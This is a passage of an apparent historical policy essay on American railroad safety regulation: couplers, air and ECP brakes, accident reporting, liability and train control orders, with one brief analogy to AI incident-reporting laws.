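The new couplers may have caused that fall even if the law was not what led railroads to adopt them. Aldrich writes that railroads began to deploy the new equipment after 1888 because it promised higher productivity as well as safety, and that the ICC's first accident statistics had already sped up adoption before Congress acted. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage 1998) emphasizes the industry's own rules more. In this account, railroads that signed the MCB's interchange agreement had to use the Janney coupler for commercial reasons from 1887, six years before the Act. But few freight cars had a coupler of that type by 1890, so the agreement evidently did little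 to change the cars already in service.

Railroads also had to start converting years early to meet the deadline, so the Act may have caused some of the early fall in casualties. A cleaner test of its effect would need similar railroads that the Act did not cover, but it covered nearly all of them. Hersch and Netter (1990) also studied the Act in *The impact of early safety legislation*.

### Other dangers, and the British railways

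Coupling was never the main cause of death among trainmen. According to the ICC, one in 115 trainmen was killed in 1893, or about 1,560 men. Coupling accounted for a fifth of those deaths but 44 percent of all casualties. More men died while braking than while coupling. To slow a freight train, brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars and turned a hand wheel on each one, and some fell off or struck low bridges. Aldrich compares the death rates for both jobs with British figures.

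| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| All American railroad workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| All British railroad workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

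The American rows alone are good evidence that the new equipment worked. Trainmen's deaths from coupling and braking, the two causes the 1893 Act addressed, fell between 1895 and 1901. Their death rate from all other causes rose by about 60 percent as traffic recovered, from 2.81 to 4.54 per thousand. A general improvement in care or change in record-keeping would have moved all of these rates in the same direction. According to a newspaper report, *Safety Appliances in Coupling Cars*, the ICC's comparison of 1893 with 1908 also showed trainmen's casualties from coupling falling while their casualties from other accidents increased.

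Some people in the industry drew a different lesson from the rising total. Richards argued in *Railroad Accidents* that accidents should have decreased after so much spending on safety appliances and better track, and that employees "must find a way" to reduce them. But the total was a poor test of the appliances, because couplers could not prevent collisions or broken rails. For the same reason, the death rate of all American railroad workers fell only slightly, from 2.67 in 1889 to 2.50 in 1901, while coupling became much safer.

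British railways still coupled freight wagons by hand in these years, so their record gives some idea of what might have happened in America without automatic couplers. Between 1889 and 1901 the coupling death rate fell by 55 percent in America and by 21 percent in Britain. If the American rate had fallen by only 21 percent, about 120 more trainmen would have died in 1901.

That estimate needs correcting because the American coupling rate listed for 1889 is doubtful. Aldrich's table marks it with a letter referring to a note that is missing, and it is identical to the 1893 rate in McDonald's figures. It may well be the 1893 rate, placed in the 1889 column because no older figure was available. Starting from 1895 avoids this problem. Between 1895 and 1901, the rate fell by 35 percent in America and 11 percent in Britain, and the same calculation gives about 60 deaths avoided in 1901.

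Britain had neither the coupler nor the law, so the comparison cannot separate the coupler's effect from the law's. The two industries also differed in ways that affected safety. Aldrich describes American lines as cheaply built, with few signals and mostly freight traffic, which was more dangerous to workers than passenger traffic. The death rate of British trainmen from all causes fell by almost half in these twelve years without an American-style equipment law. Railway work could evidently become safer for other reasons, although in America the other risks were growing then.

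### What railroads had to report

The early figures are only as reliable as the reports they are based on. McDonald reprints counts that another trade journal, the *Railroad Gazette*, made before the Act. For 1892 it listed 460 employee deaths under five causes: defects of the road, defects of equipment, negligence in operating, obstructions or malice, and unexplained. None of the five is coupling, and the total is less than a third of the number of trainmen the ICC recorded as killed in 1893. The journal apparently counted deaths in train wrecks and left out men who died one at a time in freight yards.

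The ICC at first took accident figures from the railroads' annual reports. In March 1901 Congress required interstate railroads to report accidents directly to the commission, but McDonald considers that law too vague and the commission's powers under it too weak. The Accident Reports Act of 1910 replaced it and required railroads to report, under oath, the nature and causes of every collision, derailment or other operating accident that injured someone or damaged equipment or track. Failure to report was a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $100. The ICC decided the form of the reports, and could investigate serious accidents and summon witnesses. The railroads did not much like these process requirements, but they preferred one national system to a different one in each state.

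The new law changed the statistics at once. Railroads recorded 2,610 employee deaths and 75,006 injuries in 1909, and 3,715 deaths and 171,417 injuries in 1913. The number of injuries for each death rose from 29 to 46, which McDonald attributes to minor injuries that companies had seldom recorded before. The injury count alone would suggest that railroad work had become more than twice as dangerous in four years. Similarly, according to Savage, a broader definition of injury led to a threefold increase in reported cases in 1975. The first counts under laws that require AI developers to report incidents will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

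The coupling table ends before the 1910 law, but the 1901 law, which changed the reporting rules, falls in the middle of it. Better reporting should have added injuries to the later years and hidden part of the improvement, as the *Railway Age Gazette* suspected. The switch to direct reports may instead have caused some minor injuries to drop out, but that could not explain the whole decline, because the injury rate had already fallen by 30 percent in 1900, the year before the change.

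### The price of an accident

Trainmen's unions were impressed by the 1893 Act and campaigned for more laws like it. Congress responded with a long series of rules on locomotives and freight cars, including a 1910 act on ladders, steps and hand brakes. Aldrich thinks that most of these rules probably did some good but that together they had little effect, because they "addressed rather minor risks". The coupler rule had dealt with a single device that caused thousands of injuries a year, and few hazards of that size were left.

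Aldrich gives more credit to laws that raised the cost of accidents. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything from the employer, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In 1908 Congress passed an employers' liability law for railroad workers in interstate commerce. It sharply limited the defenses a company could use in court. The 1893 Act had removed only one defense, and only in cases involving unlawful equipment. The cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. Large companies began to set up safety departments and committees of managers and workers, and to look for hazards that no statute mentioned.

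These sums help to explain why railroads had not bought couplers for safety's sake. At $200 each, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the whole industry about $62,000, while opponents of the Act put the price of the new equipment at $25 million or more. At $2,000 each, a year's deaths would have cost $620,000, or 2.5 percent of $25 million. Injury claims would have added to the railroads' costs, and opponents had reason to exaggerate the price of the equipment. But higher liability would probably not have been enough to make railroads convert, because a railroad that converted its own cars still had to handle other railroads' unconverted ones. Liability works better for dangers that one company can remove by itself, such as an unguarded machine or a badly run yard.

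The timing only loosely supports Aldrich's argument. Employee deaths fell from 4,534 in 1907 to 2,610 in 1909, but traffic slumped in those years, and Congress had also barred train crews from working more than 16 hours at a stretch. Deaths then rose until 1913 before falling to 2,687 in 1916. Savage's figures, which adjust for hours worked, start in 1920 and show the fatality rate falling 37 percent over the following decade. If liability changed how companies behaved, much of the benefit took more than ten years to appear, and Aldrich names lower labor turnover as another cause.

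Research on modern workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, is also a reason for caution. Shapiro's *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (1998) describes a review of sixteen studies, most of which found that injuries stayed the same or increased when benefits rose. Workers may report more injuries when a claim pays better, and insurance can shield a company from the cost of its accidents. Deaths are harder to over-report, and one study Shapiro cites estimated that the average fatality rate would have been 22 percent higher without workers' compensation.

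Employers also pay for danger through wages if workers demand more money for riskier jobs. A railroad that paid such a premium would have had a reason to buy safer equipment even before the courts made accidents expensive. Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945*, found that these premiums shrank as unions grew and the federal government became more involved in setting railroad pay. Over the same period, Congress increased employers' liability in stages, so railroads paid less for risk through wages and more through claims.

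### Inspecting locomotives

Steam locomotives posed a different problem from couplers, because a boiler that was sound when new could become deadly if neglected. Congress passed a boiler inspection law in 1911 and extended it to the rest of the locomotive in 1915, despite long opposition from the railroads. According to McDonald, boiler-related accidents fell from 892 in 1915 to 83 in 1935. Deaths in these accidents fell from 86 to 12, and injuries fell from 1,108 to 87.

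These falls are proportionally larger than those the coupler rule produced, but they come from comparing only two years, and the second was in the Great Depression, when railroads ran fewer locomotives. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, tested the inspection bureau's claims against published and unpublished records and found that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s. It did so partly by dealing with agency problems, in which employees or managers act against the interests of their company. A repair shop might put off work that the railroad's owners would have wanted done, and an outside inspector could catch it.

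McDonald and Aldrich disagree about the expense of inspection. McDonald writes that railroads gained from it because locomotives spent more time in service and cost less to maintain in the long run. Aldrich reports that the bureau won compliance by stressing such benefits, but a statistical model for 1923 to 1932 suggests that the safety gains came at a high cost. Safety improvements stalled after 1932.

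## Power brakes, from the 1887 trials to electronic control

The 1893 Act also required power brakes on freight trains, so that brakemen would no longer have to set hand brakes from the roofs of moving cars. Trains with hand brakes usually needed at least 1,600 feet to stop from 30 miles an hour. George Westinghouse's first air brake, which he demonstrated in the late 1860s, cut that to about 500 feet on passenger trains of the Pennsylvania Railroad. A pump on the locomotive compressed air, and the engineer sent it through a pipe to a cylinder under each car, where it pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and the rear cars had no power brakes.

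### How the automatic brake works

Westinghouse removed that danger in 1872 with the automatic brake, which a fall in pressure applies. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air, the reservoir, and a "triple valve" that links the pipe, the reservoir and the brake cylinder. Eshelman, Shelleman and Henderson (1978), in *Brake System Design Optimization*, a survey for the FRA, describe how the system operates:

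1. Before departure, the locomotive pumps air through the pipe into every reservoir until the pressure throughout the train reaches, for example, 70 pounds per square inch. The brakes are off.
2. To slow the train, the engineer lets air out of the pipe until its pressure falls to 64 pounds. The reservoirs are still at 70, and on each car the difference moves a piston in the valve, which opens a passage from the reservoir to the cylinder.
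3. Air flows into the cylinder and applies the brake until the reservoir has also fallen to 64 pounds. Letting more air out of the pipe adds more force, up to the point where the reservoir and the cylinder are at the same pressure.
4. To release the brakes, the engineer restores the pressure in the pipe. The piston moves back, the cylinder empties into the open air and the reservoir refills.

When a train breaks in two, the hoses at the break separate and the brake pipe empties. The brakes then come on in both halves, powered by air stored in a reservoir on each car. A burst hose has the same effect. This protection depends on full reservoirs, which an engineer can drain by braking repeatedly on a long descent.

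The single pipe supplies the air and carries the signal to brake, a drop in pressure that starts at the locomotive and takes time to reach the last car. The delay mattered little on a ten-car passenger train, but it nearly kept railroads from using the air brake on long freight trains.

### The Burlington trials

In 1886 an MCB committee tested five brakes on 50-car freight trains near Burlington, Iowa. Three were buffer brakes, which worked by the pressure of one car against the next as the locomotive slowed. They jolted the train so badly that the committee soon ruled them out, which left Westinghouse's brake and a vacuum brake.

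Westinghouse's brake did well in ordinary stops but caused violent shocks in emergency stops. Usselman explains that air drained only from the front of the pipe, so pressure fell there long before it fell at the rear. The brakes on the fiftieth car took about 20 seconds to reach full force. The front cars slowed first, and slack in the couplings let the rear cars crash into those ahead. The committee approved none of the brakes and invited the makers to return the following spring.

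Westinghouse returned in 1887 with a faster valve. In an emergency it let air out of the pipe at every car, so each car passed the signal to the next. This cut the delay at the fiftieth car to about six seconds. But the new valve also made each brake more powerful, and the shocks were worse. They threw observers the length of the rear car, and at least one person broke a leg.

Other makers had turned to electricity because a current could open valves along the whole train at once. One electric brake performed almost perfectly until a broken wire disabled it on the last stop. Westinghouse had also fitted some alternative electric valves, which worked well. The committee concluded that the best freight brake would use air to supply the force and electricity to send the signal. According to Eshelman and colleagues, the MCB recommended this type as the standard, but the railroads quickly reversed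 the decision because they did not want to refit their cars with the crude electrical parts of the time.

Westinghouse distrusted wiring on freight cars because they traveled across the continent and stood for weeks on remote sidings. Within months he widened the pipe from 1 inch to 1¼ inches and redesigned the valve again. The wider pipe carried a pressure wave to the rear almost immediately, triggering each valve to release pipe air straight into that car's brake cylinder. The last car now responded in about two and a half seconds. That autumn he sent a 50-car train on a tour of a dozen cities. Running empty at 20 miles an hour, it could stop within 200 feet without a shock.

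In 1888 the committee set performance requirements for a freight brake instead of choosing a particular one. The brake had to stop 50 empty cars from 20 miles an hour within 200 feet on level track, without shock, and hold a train near 15 miles an hour down a specified slope. The committee also set an interface standard by requiring the hose to connect with Westinghouse's. The MCB adopted the quick-action air brake as its standard in 1889.

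In principle any maker could meet these conditions, but Westinghouse's main American rival, the New York company, was still struggling with its brake when Congress passed the Act. In May 1893 the Railroad Gazette reviewed every important trial of that brake. The first version had caused severe shocks, and later versions had failed to release. In one comparison, shocks measured at most 6 inches on the Westinghouse train and averaged about 28 inches on the New York train.

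If Congress had responded to Coffin's early campaign in 1885 by requiring air brakes on every freight train, it would have mandated a brake that did not yet work on long trains. A law based on the committee's mid-1887 advice might have required wiring that soon failed. An early mandate could have worked if it had been limited to lines where air brakes were already useful, especially those in the western mountains, where trains were short and cars seldom left their own railroad. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 percent of its freight cars, according to historical notes published by Stanford University.

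A technology-forcing rule with a distant deadline might also have produced the quick-action valve, but the trials already put heavy pressure on inventors. The committee rejected every brake that failed, and the winner could expect orders for about a million cars. The prospect of legislation probably added pressure too, if Coffin's story of the railroad official is accurate.

### From a "sufficient number" to 85 percent

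Section 1 of the 1893 Act required each train to have "a sufficient number" of cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. This performance requirement allowed a gradual changeover. Unlike automatic couplers, air brakes are useful even if only some cars in a train have them, as long as an unbroken pipe connects those cars to the locomotive. But the wording left room for a railroad and an inspector to disagree about what number was sufficient.

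Congress replaced this judgment with a minimum in 1903 and authorized the ICC to raise it. McDonald gives the dates of the increases.

| Year | Minimum share of cars with power brakes | Cars required in a 40-car train |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 Act | "A sufficient number" | Depends on the train |
| 1903 | 50 percent | 20 |
| 1905 | 75 percent | 30 |
| 1910 | 85 percent | 34 |

An inspector could check compliance by counting cars, and the ICC could raise the figure as railroads equipped more of them, without asking Congress to amend the law. McDonald notes that virtually all cars now have power brakes, so in practice the rule requires railroads to keep those brakes working.

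A simple rule applies even where it does little good. In a 1959 case about moving cars between yards and customers, a trial court found that connecting the air brakes would not have made the movements safer. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the requirement anyway, because Congress had already set the policy and courts were not to reconsider it case by case.

### The right to refuse cars

Section 3 of the 1893 Act let railroads put pressure on one another. A railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars could "lawfully refuse to receive" cars from other railroads or from shippers unless their brakes worked with its own. It needed this permission because common carriers generally had a duty to accept the traffic that others offered them.

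A railroad with air brakes had good reason to use this right. Every unbraked car it accepted made it harder to assemble a legal train, and cars without a connecting pipe had to go at the back. Refusal could cost the cars' owner much more than the $100 fine, because it meant unloading the freight at the junction or losing the business. The threat grew as more railroads converted, since fewer lines would take the old cars. The ICC had only a few inspectors, but railroad employees already examined cars at every junction.

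A railroad that refused a car also lost the revenue from hauling it, so a railroad short of traffic might accept the car anyway. Section 3 also favored whichever brake design had spread first, because it protected brakes that worked with those already in use. A car with a better but incompatible brake would have faced refusal at the same junctions. The railroads later wrote the right to refuse cars into their own interchange rules. Eshelman and colleagues contrast the two systems of enforcement in 1978: the industry could refuse a car, while the FRA could collect a fine.

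Less than 8 percent of freight cars had automatic air brakes in 1889. By 1910, nearly 99 percent had train brakes (all but 27,809 of 2,135,121), according to ICC figures that Webb cites. The law was not responsible for the whole increase, because heavier and faster trains needed air brakes in any case. Its main effect was probably to make railroads install brakes if they would otherwise have relied on their neighbors' braked cars.

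### The AB brake

Freight trains kept getting longer, and by the 1920s the shocks had returned. The ICC held hearings and reported in July 1924 that better brakes were possible and essential to safety. It asked the American Railway Association to test existing and new equipment rather than choosing a brake itself, and the association ran the tests at Purdue University in Indiana.

One idea being tested was graduated release, which lets an engineer ease the brakes off a little at a time. It worked on passenger trains but failed on long freight trains. With 65 to 70 cars and 3,500 feet of pipe, engineers could not keep to a safe speed downhill, and crews spent much time releasing brakes by hand at the rear. If the ICC had ordered graduated release because it worked on passenger trains, that would have been the same mistake as passing an air brake law in 1885.

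The tests led to the AB brake, which became the standard for new cars in 1933. It acted much faster on 150-car trains, and in an emergency it built up force gradually enough to reduce the shocks. It used the same pipe as the older brakes, so railroads could mix old and new cars in one train while they converted.

The railroads still had to pay to refit their old cars. In 1934, 80 percent of the association's members voted to do so within ten years, a decision that bound every member. Time's *Air Brakes* reported that only 30,000 cars had the new brake, while some 2 million had older types. At $145 a set, refitting them all would cost $290 million, and most railroads had no cash to spare in the Depression. They expected to save money eventually, because one train of 150 cars was much cheaper to run than two of 75, but they needed the brake on every car to get the full benefit. McDonald says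 the industry required the AB brake on all interchanged cars from January 1, 1935. Since the railroads had ten years to refit, the changeover probably began on that date.

In 1929, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, three of the unions asked the ICC to require brake pipes that connected automatically. The AB brake did not include this feature, and crews were still joining the hoses by hand in 1978.

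Federal law did not take over the industry's brake standards until 1958. In the *Power or Train Brakes Safety Appliance Act of 1958*, Congress required the commission to adopt the rules of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the successor to the American Railway Association, for installing, inspecting, maintaining and repairing brakes. The rules dated from 1925 and had been revised several times. As with drawbar heights in 1893, Congress relied on the industry's standards, but this time it also made them harder to change. An AAR committee could revise its own rules by ballot, but the ICC could change the federal version only after a hearing and "solely for the purpose of achieving safety". A change that only saved money on inspections would not qualify.

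Brakes continued to improve under the 1958 law. A new valve that needed less maintenance appeared in 1962 and became standard on new cars in 1974. But each improvement had to work with the cars already in service, and by 1978 Eshelman and colleagues thought designers were close to the physical limits of signaling through a single air pipe. Some cars by then weighed four times as much loaded as empty, so a brake strong enough for the loaded car could make its wheels slide when it was empty. Eshelman and colleagues suggested that the electric brake of 1887 might have made a substantial difference if the railroads had accepted it and spent 90 years refining it.

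### Electronic brakes for oil trains

Electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes revive that idea. Compressed air still supplies the force, but an electronic signal applies the brakes on every car at the same moment. The Regulatory Review, citing a 2006 FRA report, lists the expected benefits as shorter stops, better control, less risk of derailments and broken couplings, and lower fuel use. Transportation Technology Center, Inc., an AAR subsidiary, had already tested the brakes in ordinary service in 1996 and 1997.

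At first the government tried to make ECP brakes easier to adopt without requiring them. Two large railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, had needed a waiver from the existing brake rules to run pilot trains. In 2008 the FRA adopted the AAR's ECP standards, removed the need for such waivers and let ECP trains travel farther between brake inspections. These changes gave railroads a financial reason to convert, but ECP brakes did not come into general use.

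Shipments of crude oil by rail grew rapidly from 2008, and several trains derailed and burned. In May 2015 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), another agency of the Department of Transportation, required ECP brakes on certain trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid. The deadline was January 2021 for the most dangerous cargoes and May 2023 for the rest. This was a design requirement with two exceptions. Vantuono's *USDOT repeals ECP brake rule* explains that a railroad could instead keep the train to 30 miles an hour. It could also ask the FRA to approve another brake.

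Seven months later Congress ordered new tests and a new analysis of costs and benefits, and gave the department two years to decide whether the requirement was justified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department account for uncertainty in its forecasts and publish enough detail for others to repeat its analysis. FreightWaves' *GAO pumps the brakes on mandatory ECP* reports that the department disputed the recommendations. The AAR's president said the department had "negligible data or testing results" to support a mandate.

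The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the new tests. Their committee found the department's efforts to validate its computer models "incomplete and unconvincing", according to the Transportation Research Board's *A Review of the Department of Transportation's Plan for Analyzing and Testing* (2017). The committee could not say conclusively how ECP brakes compared with other systems in an emergency. It found weak evidence of an advantage, but did not find that ECP brakes had no advantage. The Association of American Railroads' *ECP Brakes Fact Sheet* (2023) goes further than the committee did by applying the quoted words to the department's whole approach to mandating ECP brakes.

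Supporters of the rule answered that the evidence was available elsewhere. An expert quoted in DeSmog's *National Academy Study Touts Oil-by-Rail Safety But Supports Weakening Regulations* (2017) said more detailed models did show shorter stops with ECP brakes, and DeSmog asked why the committee had not used the wider research. But the committee had been assigned to review the department's own tests and analysis.

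The department decided in December 2017 that the requirement was not economically justified, and PHMSA removed it in September 2018. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2018), the notice of repeal, estimates the effects over 20 years for three levels of oil traffic. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with future amounts discounted by 7 percent a year.

| | High traffic | Low traffic | Lowest traffic |
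|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 491.7 | 375.6 | 275.0 |
| Less damage from derailments | 78.2 | 48.2 | 37.4 |
| Savings in operation | 119.8 | 82.9 | 56.9 |
| Net result | −293.8 | −244.6 | −180.7 |

Operating savings from fuel, wheels, brake tests and fewer delays cover less than a quarter of the costs in each case, which helps explain why companies did not convert voluntarily. Tank cars account for most of the cost. Shippers and leasing companies own most of these cars, but much of the saving in fuel and inspection would go to the railroads.

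The Associated Press found that the estimate omitted between $48 million and $117 million in avoided damage, according to a report carried by iNFOnews. The department's economists had left out the most common type of derailment, in which spilled fuel burns property but does not cause mass casualties, according to a summary by SMART Transportation Division, a rail union that supported the rule. Including the missing benefits reduced the net cost to as little as $63 million in one scenario, though it remained above $200 million in others. Officials acknowledged the mistake, Fox Business' *The Latest* reported, but said it was unintentional and did not affect the repeal.

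Rare disasters matter even more to the result. Resources for the Future's *Transparency Needed in Trump's Plan to Partially Repeal PHMSA's Tank Car Rule* estimated that repeal would bring society a net benefit of $1.5 billion counting only minor derailments, but a net cost of $859 million counting major ones as well, like the 2013 derailment that killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. These estimates kept the range of benefits from the department's original 2015 analysis, whose forecasts of traffic and accidents the GAO later suggested were too high.

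PHMSA repealed the rule without the usual round of public comment, reasoning that the public had already commented on the analysis and that the agency had no discretion left. Environmental groups represented by Earthjustice (2018) appealed, arguing that this broke the law on rulemaking. The repeal came more than two years before the first deadline, so the rule never forced a railroad to run an ECP train.

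### Why the old brake is hard to replace

A car with only an ECP brake cannot work normally in an ordinary train, and an ordinary car interrupts the electronic connection in an ECP train. A company can fit both systems to a car, but then it must buy and maintain both. The AB brake avoided this problem because it responded to the same changes in air pressure as its predecessors.

The 2015 rule also partly avoided it, because the trains it covered usually keep the same cars together from loading to unloading. Railroads would still have had to spend an estimated $77 million to $140 million equipping locomotives that they also used elsewhere, and to teach crews to work with both systems. Converting the whole freight fleet might make each ECP car more useful, but the department's estimate does not show whether the gain would justify the expense.

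Railroads can also improve the old brake without modifying most of the cars. They can place extra locomotives within or behind the train, or put a radio-controlled device on the last car. Air then leaves the pipe at more than one point, so the brake signal travels less distance. The oil trains still had to use one of these methods after the repeal. These additions reduce the benefit of switching to ECP, which has to outperform the improved air brake to be worth its cost.

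Electric control would have been far easier to introduce in 1887 than later. In 1889 only about 80,000 freight cars had air brakes, and most of the fleet still needed its first set. The railroads had sound reasons to reject the wiring of that time, but by 1910 they had more than 2 million cars that depended on air signals.

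## Train control ordered in 1922 and again in 2008

Train control automatically applies the brakes when the engineer passes a stop signal or drives too fast. In 1922 and 1924 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered large railroads to install train control on selected stretches of line. In 2008 Congress required a modern version on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous gases.

Train control usually builds on block signals. A railroad divides its track into sections called blocks and places a signal at the entrance to each. The signal shows stop while another train occupies the block, and the signal before it shows caution, because a heavy train needs a long distance to stop. These signals prevent collisions only if engineers see and obey them. An automatic train stop halts the train when the engineer does not respond. Speed control brakes a speeding train until it slows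 to a set limit.

### From a resolution to an order

In 1906, Congress directed the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) by resolution to study block signals and automatic control, and the ICC submitted its report the following February (Interstate Commerce Commission, 1907). According to McDonald, the commission recommended compulsory block signals but admitted that it had too little operating data to prove their value. Congress paid for more research, and a Block Signal and Train Control Board tested equipment from 1907 to 1912. The board also favored compulsory block signals, under specified conditions, but recommended only further development of automatic stops.

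Few railroads took up that work. When the ICC surveyed them in December 1920, eleven companies reported having such devices, most of them city transit lines. The survey appears in *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C*, a 1922 *Railway Signal Engineer* article that reprints much of the commission's reasoning. The Transportation Act of 1920 had already given the ICC the power to order train control.

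The commission had strong evidence that collisions were a serious problem. Between 1906 and 1921 railroads reported 26,297 head-on and rear-end collisions, which killed 4,326 people, or about 270 a year. Its evidence that the devices worked came from three railroads that already used them, on about 150 miles of line in total. Inspectors recorded nearly 660,000 occasions when an equipped locomotive passed a signal, and on 15 of them the device treated a dangerous line as clear.

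That is one dangerous failure in 44,000 occasions, but on almost all of them the line was clear and the device had nothing to prevent. It correctly enforced a caution or stop signal about 3,000 times, so it failed about once in every 200 times it was needed. That was still much better than having no protection against an engineer's mistake.

Most of the railroads opposed the order through a joint committee. They argued that no device was ready, that they had not had time to test the newer types, that they were already cooperating, that the order covered too much track, and that they could not afford it. They also argued that the same money might save more lives if spent on block signals, second tracks, steel cars or bridges to replace road crossings, most of which would also let them carry more traffic. The ICC did not settle which should come first. It agreed that such improvements were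 desirable, but answered that train control would still be necessary after railroads had made them all.

The commission also blamed the railroads for the state of the technology. If they had acted promptly when the board "pointed the way in 1911", it wrote, engineers would already have solved many of the problems the railroads now complained of. It expected the remaining faults to emerge in use, as faults in the coupler and the air brake had.

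On June 13, 1922, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) ordered each of 49 railroads with annual revenue of at least $25 million to install train control on one passenger locomotive division by January 1, 1925. A division is the stretch of line that one locomotive normally works. The ICC required monthly progress reports and had to approve each finished installation.

### Seven makers for 45 railroads

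The order set a performance requirement. The specification, which *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* reprints from the ICC's order of January 1924, required equipment that would stop a train or control its speed in any weather in which trains could run and, as far as possible, would still work when a part broke or the power failed. The railroads could choose any device that met these conditions, and three main types were available. The ICC collected prices for these types, including installation.

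| Type | How it works | Cost per locomotive | Cost per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact ramp | A ramp beside the track touches a part of the passing locomotive | $400–$1,000 | $200–$550 |
| Intermittent induction | A magnetic device at the signal acts on the locomotive without touching it | $375–$2,100 | $400–$2,000 |
| Continuous induction | The locomotive picks up a current from the track all the way through the block | $1,000–$3,000 | $300–$1,000 |

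The Chicago & Eastern Illinois, one of the three railroads the inspectors watched, had 85 equipped locomotives and 175 ramps on 105 miles of double track. At these prices, the equipment for such a line would cost between $69,000 and $181,000. Many railroads submitted much higher estimates for their own lines.

In January 1924, before the first deadline, the ICC ordered 47 of the original railroads to equip a second division and 45 other railroads to equip their first, all by February 1926. (McDonald describes this as an order to 47 additional railroads, which confuses the two groups.) Two years later, *Train Control Progress in 1925*, an article in *Railway Signaling*, reported that the second order was in effect on 41 railroads, all from the original list, so the commission had evidently released the 45 others from the order.

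The railroads also won a softer rule. Under the 1922 specification, an engineer could not cancel an automatic stop while the train was moving, so many railroads thought a simple train stop impractical on busy lines. On July 18, 1924, the ICC allowed a "permissive feature" that let an alert engineer prevent the stop by operating a lever as the train reached the signal. Several railroads then chose the simple stop. The Baltimore & Ohio switched to an intermittent stop after signing contracts for continuous speed control on the line between Baltimore and Washington.

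The change weakened the protection, because an engineer might learn to pull the lever out of habit. The Atlantic Coast Line tried to prevent this by putting one lever on the engineer's side of the cab and another on the fireman's.

The Delaware & Hudson sued over the ICC's order, and in May 1925 a federal court upheld the order as constitutional but weakened its deadline by barring the government from collecting penalties until July 1926. The judges thought it "unfair if not absurd" to call so large a change a mere amendment. Many other railroads then asked for more time, and the ICC usually agreed, especially for those that had shown diligence.

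Apart from the three railroads with earlier installations, only the Santa Fe had finished a division by the original deadline. A year later, 24 of the 45 railroads still under the first order had finished one. Together, the 45 had signed contracts with seven makers. Fourteen were installing speed control, and 31 were installing the simple stop.

The specification did not require one railroad's locomotives to work with another's track equipment. This mattered less than it had for couplers, because locomotives usually stayed on their own railroad. Companies could get compatible equipment if they wanted it, as the New Haven did when it used devices from the two largest makers on different locomotives on the same line. But the country had isolated stretches of train control, and each new railroad that shared a line might have to fit its locomotives with another device.

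The ICC did not order a third round of divisions. We can only infer why, but it had several good reasons. Most railroads had barely begun their second division because they were waiting for the commission's verdict on the first, and by the end of 1925 the commission had issued only five final reports. It had already excused a number of companies. Doubts were also growing about how many accidents the equipment would prevent. A paper in Railway Signaling (1924) reexamined collisions the ICC had cited in 1922 and concluded that train control could do much less than the commission supposed. The paper was written for the railroads' signal engineers, who had an interest in that conclusion, but no one had fully answered the argument that the money could be better spent elsewhere.

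### The 1937 law and the speed limit

The Signal Inspection Act of 1937 gave the ICC authority to order signals or train control on any railroad. It also barred railroads from removing or modifying existing systems without the commission's permission. Railroads had to submit their rules for maintaining and operating the equipment. Most did not, so the ICC wrote its own in 1939.

A law against removal makes sense when the railroad pays for the equipment's upkeep but passengers and crews get most of the benefit. But it also makes experiments riskier, because a company that tries a device may be unable to remove it. Installed equipment can still fail. In October 1942 a freight train and a mail train collided on the Chicago & North Western near Council Bluffs, Iowa, at the end of a line the railroad had equipped under the first order. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1943) blamed a failure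 of the train control system, together with operating rules that the railroad did not enforce and its employees did not obey.

In June 1947 the ICC tied the requirement to speed instead. A railroad that ran trains at 80 miles an hour or more had to install automatic stop, speed control or cab signals, which repeat the trackside signal's indication inside the locomotive. At 79 or below it needed none of these, although ordinary block signals became compulsory for freight trains running at 50 miles an hour or more and passenger trains at 60 or more.

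People often say that railroads responded to the order by limiting their trains to 79 miles per hour. The mileage of equipped track allows a rough test of that claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) gives the ICC's 1947 count and its forecast that the order would require equipment on another 27,156 miles of track. McDonald gives the 1954 peak, and *Signal failures reported by ICC*, a 1964 trade journal article, gives the later figures.

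| Year | Miles of track with train stop or speed control | Miles with cab signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Over 14,100 | Over 8,100 | Over 22,200 |
| 1954 | Over 17,000 | | |
| 1960 | 16,645 | 8,353 | 24,998 |
| 1962 | 16,290 | 8,222 | 24,512 |
| 1964 | 15,268 | 8,207 | 23,475 |

If railroads had kept their 1947 speeds and complied, the total equipped mileage should have reached about 49,000 miles. By 1960 it had grown by only about 2,800 miles, roughly a tenth of the forecast increase. Railroads may have installed more than that while removing older equipment elsewhere, but they can hardly have installed ten times as much. On most of the affected track, they must have slowed their trains below 80 mph, stopped running the fast ones or obtained an exemption.

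The figures support the claim but do not show how much of the change was deliberate avoidance, because railroads were also losing passengers to cars and airlines. A company that expected to drop a train had little reason to buy equipment for it. The decline after 1954 probably reflects the same loss of traffic. In 1964, a few railroads were still asking for relief from the 1922 order.

The Bureau of Safety's *Tabulation of Statistics Pertaining to Signals, Interlocking, Automatic Train Control* (1948) counted 105,457 miles of railroad under block signals of some kind, so automatic stops and speed control never covered more than a modest part of the signaled network.

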